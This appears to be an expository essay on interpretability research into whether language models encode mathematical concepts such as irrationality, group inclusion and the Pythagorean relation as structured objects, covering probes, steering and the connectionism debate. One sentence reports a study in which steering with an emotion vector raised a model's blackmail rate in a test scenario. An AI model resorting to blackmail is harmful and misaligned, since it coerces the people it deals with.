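# Whether Language Models Represent Mathematical Concepts as Structured Objects or as Distributed Associations

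## What it would mean for a model to hold a mathematical concept

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the start of a passage, the network computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A program then picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Language models can state what an irrational number is and use the Pythagorean theorem to find the side of a triangle. These abilities don't show how the network represents the concepts involved. It might hold something organised like a definition, with parts that fill different roles, or a record of which words and topics appear together that is good enough to produce the right sentence in most settings.

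Philosophers and psychologists argued over a similar question in the 1980s, whether the human mind works on symbols, but they could not observe the mind's computations directly. With a language model, researchers can record every number the network computes, change any of them, and see the effect.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a new list for each token from that token's previous list and those of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In a large model, an activation contains thousands of numbers, so it is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and activations differ in how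 far they lie along it.

Suppose a model's activations at some layer are lists of three numbers, which average (3, 2, 4) over many passages about irrational numbers and (0, −2, 4) over passages about other things. The difference between the two averages, (3, 4, 0), is a concept vector. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a new passage produces the activation (2, 1, 4), its position along d is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 4 × 0 = 2. On the same scale, the passages about irrational numbers average 3.4 and the others −1.6, so the new passage looks more like the ones about irrational numbers.

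The rule "answer yes above 0.9", where 0.9 is the midpoint between the two averages, is a crude probe. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They fit it on labelled examples and then test it on new ones. Most probes are linear, so training produces a direction and a cut-off. This direction may differ from the concept vector, because training finds the direction that best separates the labelled examples.

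Unlike probing, steering changes the model's activations: the researcher adds a vector to them while the model writes. Adding 3d to (2, 1, 4) gives (3.8, 3.4, 4), which raises the reading along d from 2 to 5. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) recount a well-known case in which other researchers found and amplified a component that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept coming back to the bridge.

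Ablation removes part of an activation to see whether the output depends on it. Subtracting 2d from the same activation leaves (0.8, −0.6, 4), which has a reading of zero along d and is unchanged at right angles to d. Some researchers set the reading to its average over many texts instead of to zero. Patching replaces a value with one from another input. If a second passage has a reading of 4.5, the researcher gives the first passage that reading, leaves the rest of its activation alone, and checks whether the output moves towards what the second passage would have produced. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the general operation as fixing a variable to the value it would take on a different input. The replacement is therefore always a value that the model reaches on some input, whereas steering with a large enough push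 can produce an activation that no text would.

### Spread out or structured

People who call a representation "distributed" sometimes mean that it is a pattern over many units, where a unit is one number in an activation, and sometimes mean that it has no internal organisation. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on the idea that neural networks could replace symbols, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) complained at length that their opponents confused these two separate properties. They define a representation as having constituents if and only if its parts themselves represent something. "Mary" is a constituent of the sentence "John loves Mary" because it names Mary. But when many units jointly represent Mary, a single unit may represent nothing, so a pattern can cover thousands of units and still have no constituents.

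Structure also doesn't require a separate unit for each part. McCoy and colleagues show this with pairs of letters. In a small version of their example, A is 1, C is 3, and the pair CA is (3, 1), so each letter has its own slot. If we instead store the sum and difference of the two numbers, we get (4, 2). Neither number stands for a single letter, but half of (sum + difference) returns the first letter and half of (sum − difference) returns the second. By contrast, if we give each letter its own vector, A = (1, 2) and C = (3, 1), and add the vectors, CA and AC both become (4, 3), so the order is lost.

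| Scheme | CA | AC | One unit per letter? | Order recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slots | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | yes | yes |
| Sum and difference | (4, 2) | (4, −2) | no | yes |
| Adding letter vectors | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | no | no |

The middle row is both distributed and structured, so the two properties are compatible. Finding that a concept has no unit of its own therefore doesn't show whether it has parts.

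Much of the research on language models starts from the bottom row. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. McCoy and colleagues point out that this hypothesis unifies several popular methods, including linear probes, and that addition ignores order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" therefore get the same sum, as do 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

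An obvious repair is to make the role part of the concept, with one vector for "3 as numerator" and another, unrelated one for "3 as denominator". Fodor and Pylyshyn considered the same repair for sentences, with features such as John-as-subject, and found that it fails as soon as there are two relations to keep track of, as when John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. Similarly, the sums 3/7 + 2/5 and 3/5 + 2/7 both have the features 3-as-numerator, 7-as-denominator, 2-as-numerator and 5-as-denominator, but the first equals 29/35 and the second 31/35. Finer features, such as "3 as the numerator over 7", would distinguish the sums, but then the number of primitive features grows towards the number of expressions in the language, and nothing connects 3 over 7 with 3 over 5. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, for much the same reason. They propose instead that each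 filler and each role has its own vector, and that the two are combined by multiplication.

In the fraction 3/7, the numerator and denominator are roles, and 3 and 7 are the fillers that occupy them. A structured representation keeps its parts, their roles and the direction of any relation between them distinct, and allows them to be recombined. A distributed association is a pattern over many units that records which items tend to occur together, but not which item fills which role.

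### Two concepts to test

A real number x is irrational if there are no integers p and q with x = p/q. The number 0.75 is rational because it equals 3/4, while the square root of 2 is irrational because no such fraction exists. Because the definition is a negation, it gives no positive feature to look for. In ordinary text, however, the word "irrational" often appears near roots, π and decimals that never end, and a model that had learned only these associations would do well on most sentences. It might fail on near misses, which are examples that satisfy a broader concept but not the one being tested. The square root of 9 is a root but equals 3, and the decimal 0.333… never ends but equals 1/3, so both are rational.

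A structured representation of irrationality would have to separate the negation from what it negates and track how much of the statement it covers. "There are no integers p and q with x = p/q" and "there are integers p and q with x ≠ p/q" use nearly the same words, but the first defines irrationality and the second is true of every number, including 1/2, since 1/2 is not 1/3. The representation would also need to place p above q in the fraction and let p and q stand for any integers. Since the definition of an irrational number contains the definition of a rational one, we would expect the representation of "irrational" to contain the representation of "rational", not just to lie near it.

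The Pythagorean relation is different because it holds among three quantities. In a right triangle, a² + b² = c², where a and b are the legs (the sides that meet at the right angle) and c is the hypotenuse (the side opposite it). The legs can be swapped, but swapping a leg with the hypotenuse makes the equation false. For example, 3² + 4² = 5², but 3² + 5² ≠ 4². The choice of letters is arbitrary, so if the hypotenuse is labelled a, the correct equation is b² + c² = a². A model that had only memorised the string "a² + b² = c²" would get this wrong.

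The theorem also has a converse, in which the equation implies the right angle rather than following from it. A carpenter who knows that a corner is square can use the theorem to find the diagonal, while one who measures sides of 3, 4 and 5 can use the converse to conclude that the corner is square. Because both statements are true, a reader or a model can easily confuse them without anyone noticing. A triangle with sides 5, 6 and 8 is a near miss. It looks right-angled and can be described with the same vocabulary, but 5² + 6² is 61 and 8² is 64, so its largest angle is about 93 degrees. A structured representation would distinguish the legs from the hypotenuse, treat the two legs alike, and keep the condition separate from the conclusion so that the inference could run in either direction.

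### Three positions on symbols and networks

The 1980s dispute over connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units, was about human thought. The positions apply to language models with little change.

On one view, symbolic rules describe behaviour but need not correspond to anything in the mechanism that produces it. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, illustrate this with the honeycomb. A rule can describe its regular shape, but the shape comes from forces between balls of wax, and the rule is not stated anywhere in the process. Their own model was a network with one set of units for the sounds of a verb's root and another for the sounds of its past tense. All connections started at zero and were adjusted slightly after each wrong output. After training on 460 verbs, the network was tested on 86 unfamiliar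 ones, 72 of them regular. Its definite responses included the correct form for 60 of the 72. It also produced "clung" for "cling", and "membled" for "mail". They wrote that the network "merely reflects the statistics" of the verb forms. They still kept linguistic rules as close characterisations of what speakers do, and did not claim that science can do without them. Applied to mathematics, their view would allow a model's answers to agree with the Pythagorean theorem even if nothing inside the model expresses the theorem.

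Fodor and Pylyshyn held that this could not work for thought in general. They argued from systematicity, the fact that some abilities occur together. English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who had memorised parts of a phrase book might know only one of these sentences. Systematicity is to be expected if sentences, and the thoughts behind them, are built from the same parts in different arrangements, but it is unexplained if each sentence or thought has no parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that mental representations have constituents and that mental processes operate on their form. A machine with this design can derive P from any expression of the form "P and Q", however complicated P is.

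They did not object to networks as the hardware on which such a system runs, but they denied that a network could succeed without the symbols. They also set a causal condition. A system that contains structured expressions does not qualify unless its operation depends on that structure.

Gary Marcus reached a related but more flexible view, starting from the ease with which people extend universal relationships to unfamiliar items. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) observes that anyone told "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can infer "frum". *Cognitive Architecture*, the opening chapter of his later book *The Algebraic Mind*, splits symbol manipulation into three hypotheses that can be true or false independently. The first is that the mind represents abstract relationships between variables, where a variable is a placeholder for any member of a category, as p and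 q can stand for any integers. The second is that the mind has recursively structured representations, so it can distinguish the book that is on the table from the table that is on the book. The mathematical counterpart is an expression nested inside another, as in √(a² + b²). The third is that the mind distinguishes individuals from kinds, such as √2 from irrational numbers in general. A language model could have some of these abilities and lack the rest. Marcus argues that models consistent with symbol manipulation are more likely to succeed, but states that he cannot prove that the mind manipulates symbols.

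"Implementing" symbols needs a definition, since under a loose enough mapping almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues define it in terms of interventions. They describe the algorithm as a set of variables with causes and effects, and map states of the network onto values of those variables. The network implements the algorithm if, for every permitted intervention, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. One of their examples is a small network that takes four binary inputs, paired with an algorithm that has a variable for whether the first two inputs are equal. One unit in the network computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The first two inputs are equal exactly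 when the two units have the same value. Neither unit is enough to determine the variable, since the first unit, for example, is zero both when the inputs are equal and when only the second is on. The two units together represent the variable, which therefore has a definite place in the computation.

On the third position, symbolic descriptions are informative but not exact. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that a concept corresponds to a complex pattern over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. Precise laws govern the units, and descriptions at the level of concepts only approximate them, roughly as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Smolensky therefore rejected the suggestion that networks merely implement symbolic programs. His hypothesis would be false if a symbolic program gave a complete and exact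 account of behaviour. The approximation should be good for conscious rule-following and rough for intuition. Mathematics draws on both, and Smolensky imagined a system that writes proofs by generating steps intuitively and then checking each against strict rules of inference. McCoy and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, report that symbolic structures closely approximate the activations of several language models.

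Behaviour alone often cannot distinguish these positions, because all of them allow a network to answer correctly most of the time. They differ in what an investigator should find inside the network. If it relies on statistical associations, it should perform worse on patterns that were rare in training, and it may have no separable parts. If it implements the structure exactly, an experimenter should be able to swap its parts with predictable results for any filler. On Smolensky's view, a description in terms of parts should fit the network well but leave a remainder, though an imperfect measuring method could also produce one.

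### What to ask of an experiment

Dividing the dispute into five questions makes it possible to address it with experiments on a language model. Each question needs its own test because a representation may pass one and fail another.

1. Does the representation exceed word statistics? Word statistics here means a description of each text by its word counts alone. If a classifier that has only the counts can pick out the passages about irrational numbers as well as a probe can, the probe's success may reflect nothing beyond vocabulary. Near misses with matched wording are a harder test.

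2. Does it respect the order of a relation? The activations for the Pythagorean theorem and for its converse should differ in a way that tracks which statement is the condition, and the same difference should appear for other theorems and their converses.

3. Does it keep roles apart? A researcher should be able to read from the activations which side is the hypotenuse, whatever letter it bears and wherever it comes in the sentence. Detecting that a hypotenuse is under discussion is a much weaker result.

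4. Do the parts recombine? Suppose a probe for denominators has never met 11 below the line during its training, only above it. If it still identifies the denominator of 3/11, the model's code for the role does not depend on having a separate entry for each pairing. This is systematicity again, as a property of activations.

5. Does the representation affect the output? A probe can read a property that the rest of the network never uses, which would fail Fodor and Pylyshyn's causal condition. Ablation and patching test for use. The informative outcome is a specific one: after a patch that exchanges a leg and the hypotenuse, the model should give the length that follows from the exchanged roles. A vaguer change, such as more talk of triangles, could come from moving the activation towards a topic.

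## Concept vectors compared with the definitions of mathematics

Researchers have mostly built concept vectors for concepts without exact definitions, such as emotions and character traits. No one can look up how close the vectors for envy and resentment should be, so researchers usually check whether steering with the envy vector makes a model write more enviously. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because its definitions specify which concepts include which others. Gangloff (2026) carried out both checks in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*.

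### From definitions to vectors

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into another member. The operation is associative, one member (the identity) leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. Some groups, but not all, are abelian, meaning that a combined with b equals b combined with a for all members a and b.

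Gangloff recorded relations of this kind in a bank of 201 concepts. The bank contains 101 structures such as group, metric space and tree, 35 techniques such as induction, 24 constructions such as the quotient ring, 18 particular objects such as the integers, 14 properties and operations, and 9 theorems. In the inclusion graph, an arrow runs from one structure to another if every instance of the first is an instance of the second, unless the arrow already follows from others. A structure's ancestors are all the structures reachable from it along the arrows. The graph is not a tree, since 22 structures have more than one parent. The distance between two structures is the number of steps between them, following arrows in either direction.

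For each concept, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 texts of at most 200 words. It was told not to name the concept, but did so in 38% of the texts. The rule was stricter for the 18 objects, so a text about the integers never contains "group" or "ring". Most experiments then ran the texts through two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The graph tests added two more models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

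The activation at a text's last token stands for the whole text. The vector for a concept c is

v_c = μ_c − μ̄,

where μ_c is the mean activation on the texts about c, and μ̄ is the average of these means over all the concepts. Subtracting μ̄ is called centring, and it matters a good deal. When Gangloff subtracted the mean of a single baseline set of texts instead, the vectors for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.68 to 0.84. (The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) Vectors that similar mostly record what all mathematical writing has in common. After centring, the average cosine is about 0.

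Gangloff also used the same method to build a second set of vectors from word statistics. Here these statistics also cover pairs of neighbouring words, give more weight to terms that appear in few texts, and place texts with related vocabulary close together. Every result for the concept vectors has a counterpart for this second set.

### Reading a concept and writing its name

In the main steering experiment, the models continued texts about one concept while Gangloff added or subtracted the vector of its parent. Gangloff then ran the finished text through the unsteered model and took the reading along the parent's vector. An intensity of 0.3 means the added or subtracted vector is 0.3 times as long as a typical activation. On the 32-billion model, the reading moved as intended only at intensities from 0.15 to 0.55. On the 7-billion model, the range was 0.36 to 0.55 for adding and 0.24 to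 0.55 for subtracting. Weaker steering had almost no effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent.

Even inside the window, the text changed little. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the parent's vector raised the use of the parent's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 occurrences per 100 words, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.33. In responses to prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", the name of the added concept almost never appeared.

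The reading along the vector is a poor measure of these changes. Gangloff added to unsteered answers a single sentence that discussed a concept without naming it. The reading rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and another language model, used as a judge, often rated the edited answer as more about the concept. Steering raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge found almost no difference. On texts already about the narrower concept, the judge responded only to names, so its failure to detect steering there is less informative.

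Emotion vectors appear to be much stronger. Gangloff cites experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues in which an emotion vector at an intensity of only 0.05 raised a model's blackmail rate in one scenario from 22% to 72%. The comparison is rough because the models and the measured effects differ.

To explain the gap, Gangloff distinguishes the reading vector, which is the concept vector, from the writing vector, which is the direction that most raises the model's score for the concept's name as the next token. For mathematical concepts, the median cosine between the two is 0.02 on the smaller model and 0.01 on the larger, about what would be expected of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. For 48 emotions, the mean cosine is 0.06 on the smaller model and 0.09 on the larger.

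A cosine of 0.02 means that a push of length 1 along the reading vector moves the activation by only 0.02 along the writing vector. Promoting the name as much as the writing vector does would take a push 50 times as long, and the text becomes incoherent well before that. With a cosine of 0.09, a push 11 times as long is enough. Both pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular, since even a cosine of 0.09 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees.

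Most mathematical names have several tokens, which complicates the comparison. For these, Gangloff used the writing vector of the first token, such as "metric" for "metric space". But the gap between emotions and mathematical concepts remains among names with a single token. On the larger model, the correct writing vector was the closest of twelve for 78% of emotions and 28% of mathematical concepts, where guessing would give 8%. Only 15 mathematical concepts qualify for this test.

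The writing vector isn't the concept either, because when Gangloff removed it while the 7-billion-parameter model was solving problems, the model used the word much less often but still expressed the idea in other terms. A vector can therefore track a topic without producing its name, so weak steering alone doesn't show that a concept vector is wrong. The graph is a more direct test.

### Separating topics

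The first test is whether texts about a concept score higher on its vector than other texts do. Gangloff measures this with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen text about the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text about something else. Suppose two texts about groups score 5 and 3 on the vector for "group", and three other texts score 4, 1 and 0. There are six ways to pair a text about groups with one of the others. The text about groups scores higher in every pair except 3 and 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

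Concept vectors reach an AUC of 0.72 to 0.79 over most of the layers, compared with 0.98 for word statistics. The comparison favors word statistics because they describe the entire text, while the activation comes from only its last token. When Gangloff averaged the activations over all the tokens, the AUC rose to 0.95–0.97. Most of that rise comes from vocabulary, since averaging the token vectors that enter the first layer, before the network has processed any context, already gives about 0.90.

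A fairer test of whether activations add information beyond the words is to compare texts that word statistics score about equally. Among these texts, concept vectors still separate topics with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.64, or 0.76 to 0.80 with averaged activations. But the matching is loose enough that word statistics still reach 0.86 within the same sets, so some of the concept vectors' remaining performance may also come from vocabulary.

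The same holds when the models solve problems. Concept vectors detect the technique used in the models' written reasoning even when its name never appears, but word statistics do about as well. A proof by induction that never uses the word "induction" still contains phrases such as "base case". Separation therefore fails the first of the five tests set out earlier, since vocabulary could account for nearly all of it.

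### Distance without direction

A text about abelian groups is also about groups, whereas a text about groups need not concern abelian ones. If concept vectors respected inclusion, texts about "abelian group" should score nearly as high on the vector for "group" as texts about groups do, and the reverse should not hold. Gangloff measures this with a ratio. Apart from a correction for texts that helped to build the vector, it is

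r(c → c′) = (v_c · v_c′) / (v_c′ · v_c′),

where the dot is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. The ratio is 1 if texts about c score as high on c′ as its own texts do, and 0 if they score like an average text.

On 97 structures with 520 pairs of a structure and an ancestor, the ratio falls steadily with distance. It averages 0.72 to 0.85 for a structure and its parent, and 0.52 to 0.59 for an ancestor two steps away. These are the averages further out, at one layer of the 7-billion model:

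| Distance in the graph | From a structure to an ancestor | Between unrelated structures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The vectors therefore reflect how close two structures are. Word statistics show the same decline as distance grows, and after Gangloff subtracted what those statistics predict, the ratios no longer fell with distance.

The containment test found no clear sign that the vectors encode inclusion. It compares a structure's ratio to an ancestor with ratios between unrelated structures the same distance apart. Ancestors should score higher, but the AUC was only 0.49 to 0.55 across the four models. A modest effect is still possible, because the averages for the model in the table favour ancestors and its 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.66. The test also starts at distance 3, so it leaves out pairs such as "abelian group" and "group",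 which are one step apart and have no unrelated pairs at the same distance for comparison.

The directionality test compares the ratio from a structure to its ancestor with the ratio from the ancestor to the structure. The first ratio was higher for 54% to 59% of the pairs, and every interval included 50%. Results were similar with texts from Wikipedia.

In this second test, Gangloff was in effect checking only whether broader structures have shorter vectors. Suppose the vector for "group" is (2, 0) and the one for "abelian group" is (2, 1). Their dot product is 4 in either order. Dividing it by 4, the squared length of the "group" vector, gives a ratio of 1 from "abelian group" to "group". Dividing it by 5, the squared length of the "abelian group" vector, gives 0.8 in the other direction. Both ratios always have the same numerator, so when it is positive, they differ only if the vectors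 have different lengths. If a model encoded inclusion in another way, for example through a transformation that takes one vector to the other, the test would miss it.

Definitions also build new structures from old ones. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity, and a group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse. If vectors combined in the same way, the step from "monoid" to "group" should resemble the step from "ring" to "division ring", which also adds inverses. Over 21 pairs, the average cosine was 0.03 to 0.06 for steps that add the same requirement and about 0.01 for steps that add different ones. Word statistics matched steps that add the same requirement better, with an average cosine of 0.17.

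In another test, Gangloff tried to reconstruct the vectors of 14 structures from the vectors of the concepts that define them, such as "monoid" and "inverses" for "group". The best weighted sum accounted for about 20% of a structure's vector, compared with 12% to 17% for sums of the same number of random concepts. Both tests assume that parts combine by addition, so they would not detect a code that multiplies roles by fillers, like the one McCoy and colleagues propose.

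### The integers, S₃ and "abelian group"

The integers form a group under addition, and the group is abelian because the order of the numbers doesn't change the sum, as in 2 + 5 = 5 + 2. The symmetric group S₃ consists of the six ways to rearrange three items. Starting from A, B, C, swapping the first two items and then the last two gives B, C, A, but making the swaps in the reverse order gives C, A, B. S₃ is therefore a near miss, since it meets every condition for an abelian group except commutativity.

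Texts about S₃ score significantly higher than texts about the integers on the concept vector for "abelian group", although the integers are abelian and S₃ is not. S₃ also scores higher in every phrasing of the sentence "x is an abelian group". Gangloff suggests that concept vectors measure what a text is about. S₃ is the standard first example of a noncommutative group, so writing about it brings up commutativity, while writing about the integers may be about almost anything. Adding "not" to a sentence also has little effect on its score. For example, "the integers are not a field" scores about the same as "the integers are a field".

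The model's activations do distinguish the two cases. Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", 264 of them near misses, and trained a probe to predict from the last token's activation whether a statement is true. Gangloff tested the probe on each structure after training it only on statements about the others. It separated true statements from near misses with an AUC of about 0.85 on the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on the 32-billion-parameter model. In six close contrasts, including the integers and S₃, the larger model's probe got all 72 comparisons right.

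Word counts cannot explain this. The same kind of probe, trained on word counts, had an AUC of 0.58 on new objects and 0.20 on new structures, so the patterns it had learned from other structures usually produced wrong rankings on new ones. The original probe was not relying on how many structures an object belongs to either, because its AUC was still at least 0.90 among statements about a single object, where that number is constant. When Gangloff averaged out the information about the structure, a new probe did worse than chance.

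Gangloff then computed the concept vector from different activations, still as a difference of averages. For the question "Is x a c?", the new vector uses the activation at the last token of x's name. It is the average over instances of c minus the average over other objects. With the scored object left out of the averages, this vector separated instances from other objects with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the ordinary concept vector on the same questions.

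On the texts about the 18 objects, the new vector still reached 0.73 to 0.89, but it got at most two of the six close contrasts right. Many of the other comparisons are easier. For "field", one comparison requires only telling the rational numbers from S₃, but the definition also excludes the integers, which lack multiplicative inverses. The new vector may score well largely because it separates broad kinds of object.

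### What a direction for truth can show

Gangloff describes what the probe found as a truth direction shared by all the structures. A shared direction can't be the representation of "abelian group" in particular. It encodes whether the model classifies the statement as true, and the model must have used "abelian group" at an earlier stage of that classification.

That computation could either check the definition or retrieve a memorised fact. Textbooks often state that S₃ is not abelian, and a model that had memorised this would give the right verdict without representing commutativity. Holding a structure out of the probe's training data does not rule out retrieval, because the model's own training data describes that structure many times. The controls show that the verdict depends on the combination of object and structure, but this would also be true if the model retrieved a stored fact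 for each pair.

Testing the model on unfamiliar objects would help distinguish the two explanations. The integers modulo 6 (the remainders on division by 6, under addition) and S₃ are both groups with six elements, but only the first is abelian. One could rename the elements of each with meaningless symbols and give the model only the two tables that show how the symbols combine. If the truth direction still distinguished the abelian group from the other, recall of facts about named objects could not be the reason. Of the 77 objects in Gangloff's questions, 59 come from outside the bank and so are new to the vector, but they may have appeared in the model's training data.

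The probe also leaves two gaps. Its statements are about individual objects, such as "S₃ is a group", and don't contrast "every abelian group is a group" with "every group is an abelian group". Gangloff concludes that the model represents the direction of inclusion, but the evidence is for membership, a related but different relation. Gangloff also did not change activations along the truth direction, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses that direction to answer. The result passes the first of the five tests because it goes beyond word statistics on near misses with matched wording, but it is compatible with both a structured concept and a large store of facts.

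### Studies that do find hierarchies

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) report in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models represent hierarchies of concepts in a simple linear form. They studied the vector that a model stores for each token it can output. To choose the next token, the model takes the dot product of its final activation with each of these vectors, and a larger product gives that token a higher probability.

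Park and colleagues start from the requirement that adding an ideal vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more likely without favouring "parrot" over "dog". The addition changes the balance between those two words by the dot product of the "animal" vector with the difference between their stored vectors, so this product must be zero. The vector for "mammal" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it, just as (2, 1) is (2, 0) plus (0, 1). This geometry is directional because the refinement is at right angles to the parent, "animal", but not to the child, "mammal".

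They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using categories from WordNet, a database that organizes English words by meaning. They estimated the vector for each category from 70% of its words. As predicted, the other 30% had readings close to the expected value, random words had readings near zero, and the parent and the refinement were roughly at right angles.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such right angles occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. For example, four unrelated words could be represented by (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). If all four are labelled "animals" and the first two "mammals", the averages are (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and (½, ½, 0, 0). Their difference, (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), is at right angles to the average for "animals", although the vectors mean nothing.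 The right angle arises because one set of words contains the other. Park replied that when the researchers split the training words to break this overlap, the effect disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

The geometry may still come from word statistics, even though it is not only an artefact of overlapping sets. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, built word vectors from a formula in which two words occur together less often the further apart they are in WordNet. These artificial vectors gave nearly the same right angles as Gemma's. The formula depends only on distance, which is the same in both directions, so it does not specify which category includes the other. The researcher supplies that information by counting the words under "mammal" as words under "animal" too.

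This helps explain why Gangloff found no such geometry in mathematics. Gangloff used separate sets of texts for "group" and "abelian group", so the parent's vector is not an average that includes the child's examples. The vectors also come from passages of up to 200 words, whereas Park and colleagues used single tokens. When Gangloff applied their estimation method, the cosine between a parent's vector and the refinement was about −0.67, but their theory requires 0. If the parent's and child's vectors were equal in length and at right angles, this cosine would be −0.71, so "group" and "abelian group" came out almost as unrelated as two random structures.

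A different approach is to learn a transformation from child to parent. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, estimated a linear map that takes the activation for "Tokyo" in the phrase "Tokyo is part of" to a later activation for "Japan". Unlike a dot product between two vectors, this map has a direction. They fitted maps for places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on places in Asia and Africa. They did the same for people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

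On Llama 3.1 8B, directions derived from the maps identified the correct parent 75% of the time, compared with 40% for averages of the children's activations, which are closely related to concept vectors. The maps also worked better for steering. In one case, Sakata and colleagues changed the parent of the city Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. The edit affected more than the immediate parent, though they don't claim to have rewritten a complete symbolic tree.

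Sakata and colleagues, like Gangloff, found that simple averages miss directed relations that another method recovers from the same model. But they kept only facts that the model answered correctly, and most of these concern named people and places, so recall is again a possible explanation. Steering worked worst for research topics, perhaps the closest of their domains to mathematics, with success rates of 12% to 19%.

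*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) provides the best evidence for inclusion between general concepts. Xiong describes each concept by a profile of attributes, such as "can fly" and "hunts other animals", and reads each attribute along its own direction. A concept falls under a broader one if it has the attributes that matter for the broader one. If "bird" has the profile (0.7, −0.7) on these attributes and "eagle" has (0.7, 0.7), Xiong's formula gives a score of about 0.67 for "every eagle is a bird" and 0.50 for "every bird is an eagle".

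Scores of this kind recovered inclusions among WordNet's animals with an F1 of 77%, compared with 67% for profiles based on simple averages and 47% for random directions. F1 penalises both missed and false inclusions. The asymmetry comes from Xiong's formula, and another language model, GPT-4o, chose the attributes and labelled the examples. The experiment therefore shows that activations contain enough information to work out which concept includes which, but not that the model compares profiles in this way.

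Gangloff's results don't rule out the same for mathematics. The bank already contains the attributes needed to test this, including associativity, inverses and commutativity. The profiles for "group" and "abelian group" should differ mainly in commutativity.

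## Evidence on irrationality, divisibility and the Pythagorean relation

Properties of whole numbers are easier to test than definitions of algebraic structures, because a researcher can calculate the labels for as many examples as needed. Few texts mention that 91 is divisible by 7, but anyone can check that it equals 7 × 13. The usual proof that √2 is irrational also relies on divisibility. It supposes that √2 = p/q in lowest terms, so p² = 2q². Then p must be even, which makes q even too, contradicting the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms.

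### Divisibility and pairs of numbers

In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues (2025) examined language models' internal representations of binary operations, which take two inputs and produce one output, as multiplication does. They studied these representations rather than the models' answers, looking for number-theoretic properties of the inputs, the geometry of the space they come from, and algebraic properties of the operation.

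To study divisibility, researchers gave models prompts of the form "a * b =", with numbers in place of the letters, and trained probes on the activation at the equals sign to tell whether a is divisible by some number q. The models stored substantial information about divisibility.

A successful probe for whether q divides a is stronger evidence for some values of q than for others. The last digit determines whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10, so a probe for one of these could be detecting only that digit. Divisibility by 7 can't be determined from the last digit. But even a good probe for 7 finds only a property of a, whereas "q divides a" is a relation with a direction: 3 divides 12, but 12 does not divide 3. Training a separate probe for each q doesn't test whether the model represents that relation. A better test would be a single probe that takes the model's representations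 of both numbers as input and works for values of q missing from its training.

Probes also succeed very often on arithmetic. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) tested 1,620 candidate cases across three models and found that 89% were decodable. For most pairs of concepts, the probes' directions were more closely aligned than chance predicts, partly because related concepts depend on the same digits. For instance, a probe for divisibility by 6 could get much of its accuracy by detecting whether a number is even.

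Kvinge and colleagues also recovered a patch of the plane, where each pair of inputs (a, b) is the point with horizontal coordinate a and vertical coordinate b. They took activations at the equals sign in an early layer of Llama-8B, for all a and b from 0 to 100, and projected them onto the directions of greatest variation. In some cases, the projected activations were arranged like the points in the plane. Since (3, 5) and (5, 3) are different points, the first and second inputs have distinct roles in this arrangement, whereas adding up one vector per number would lose their order.

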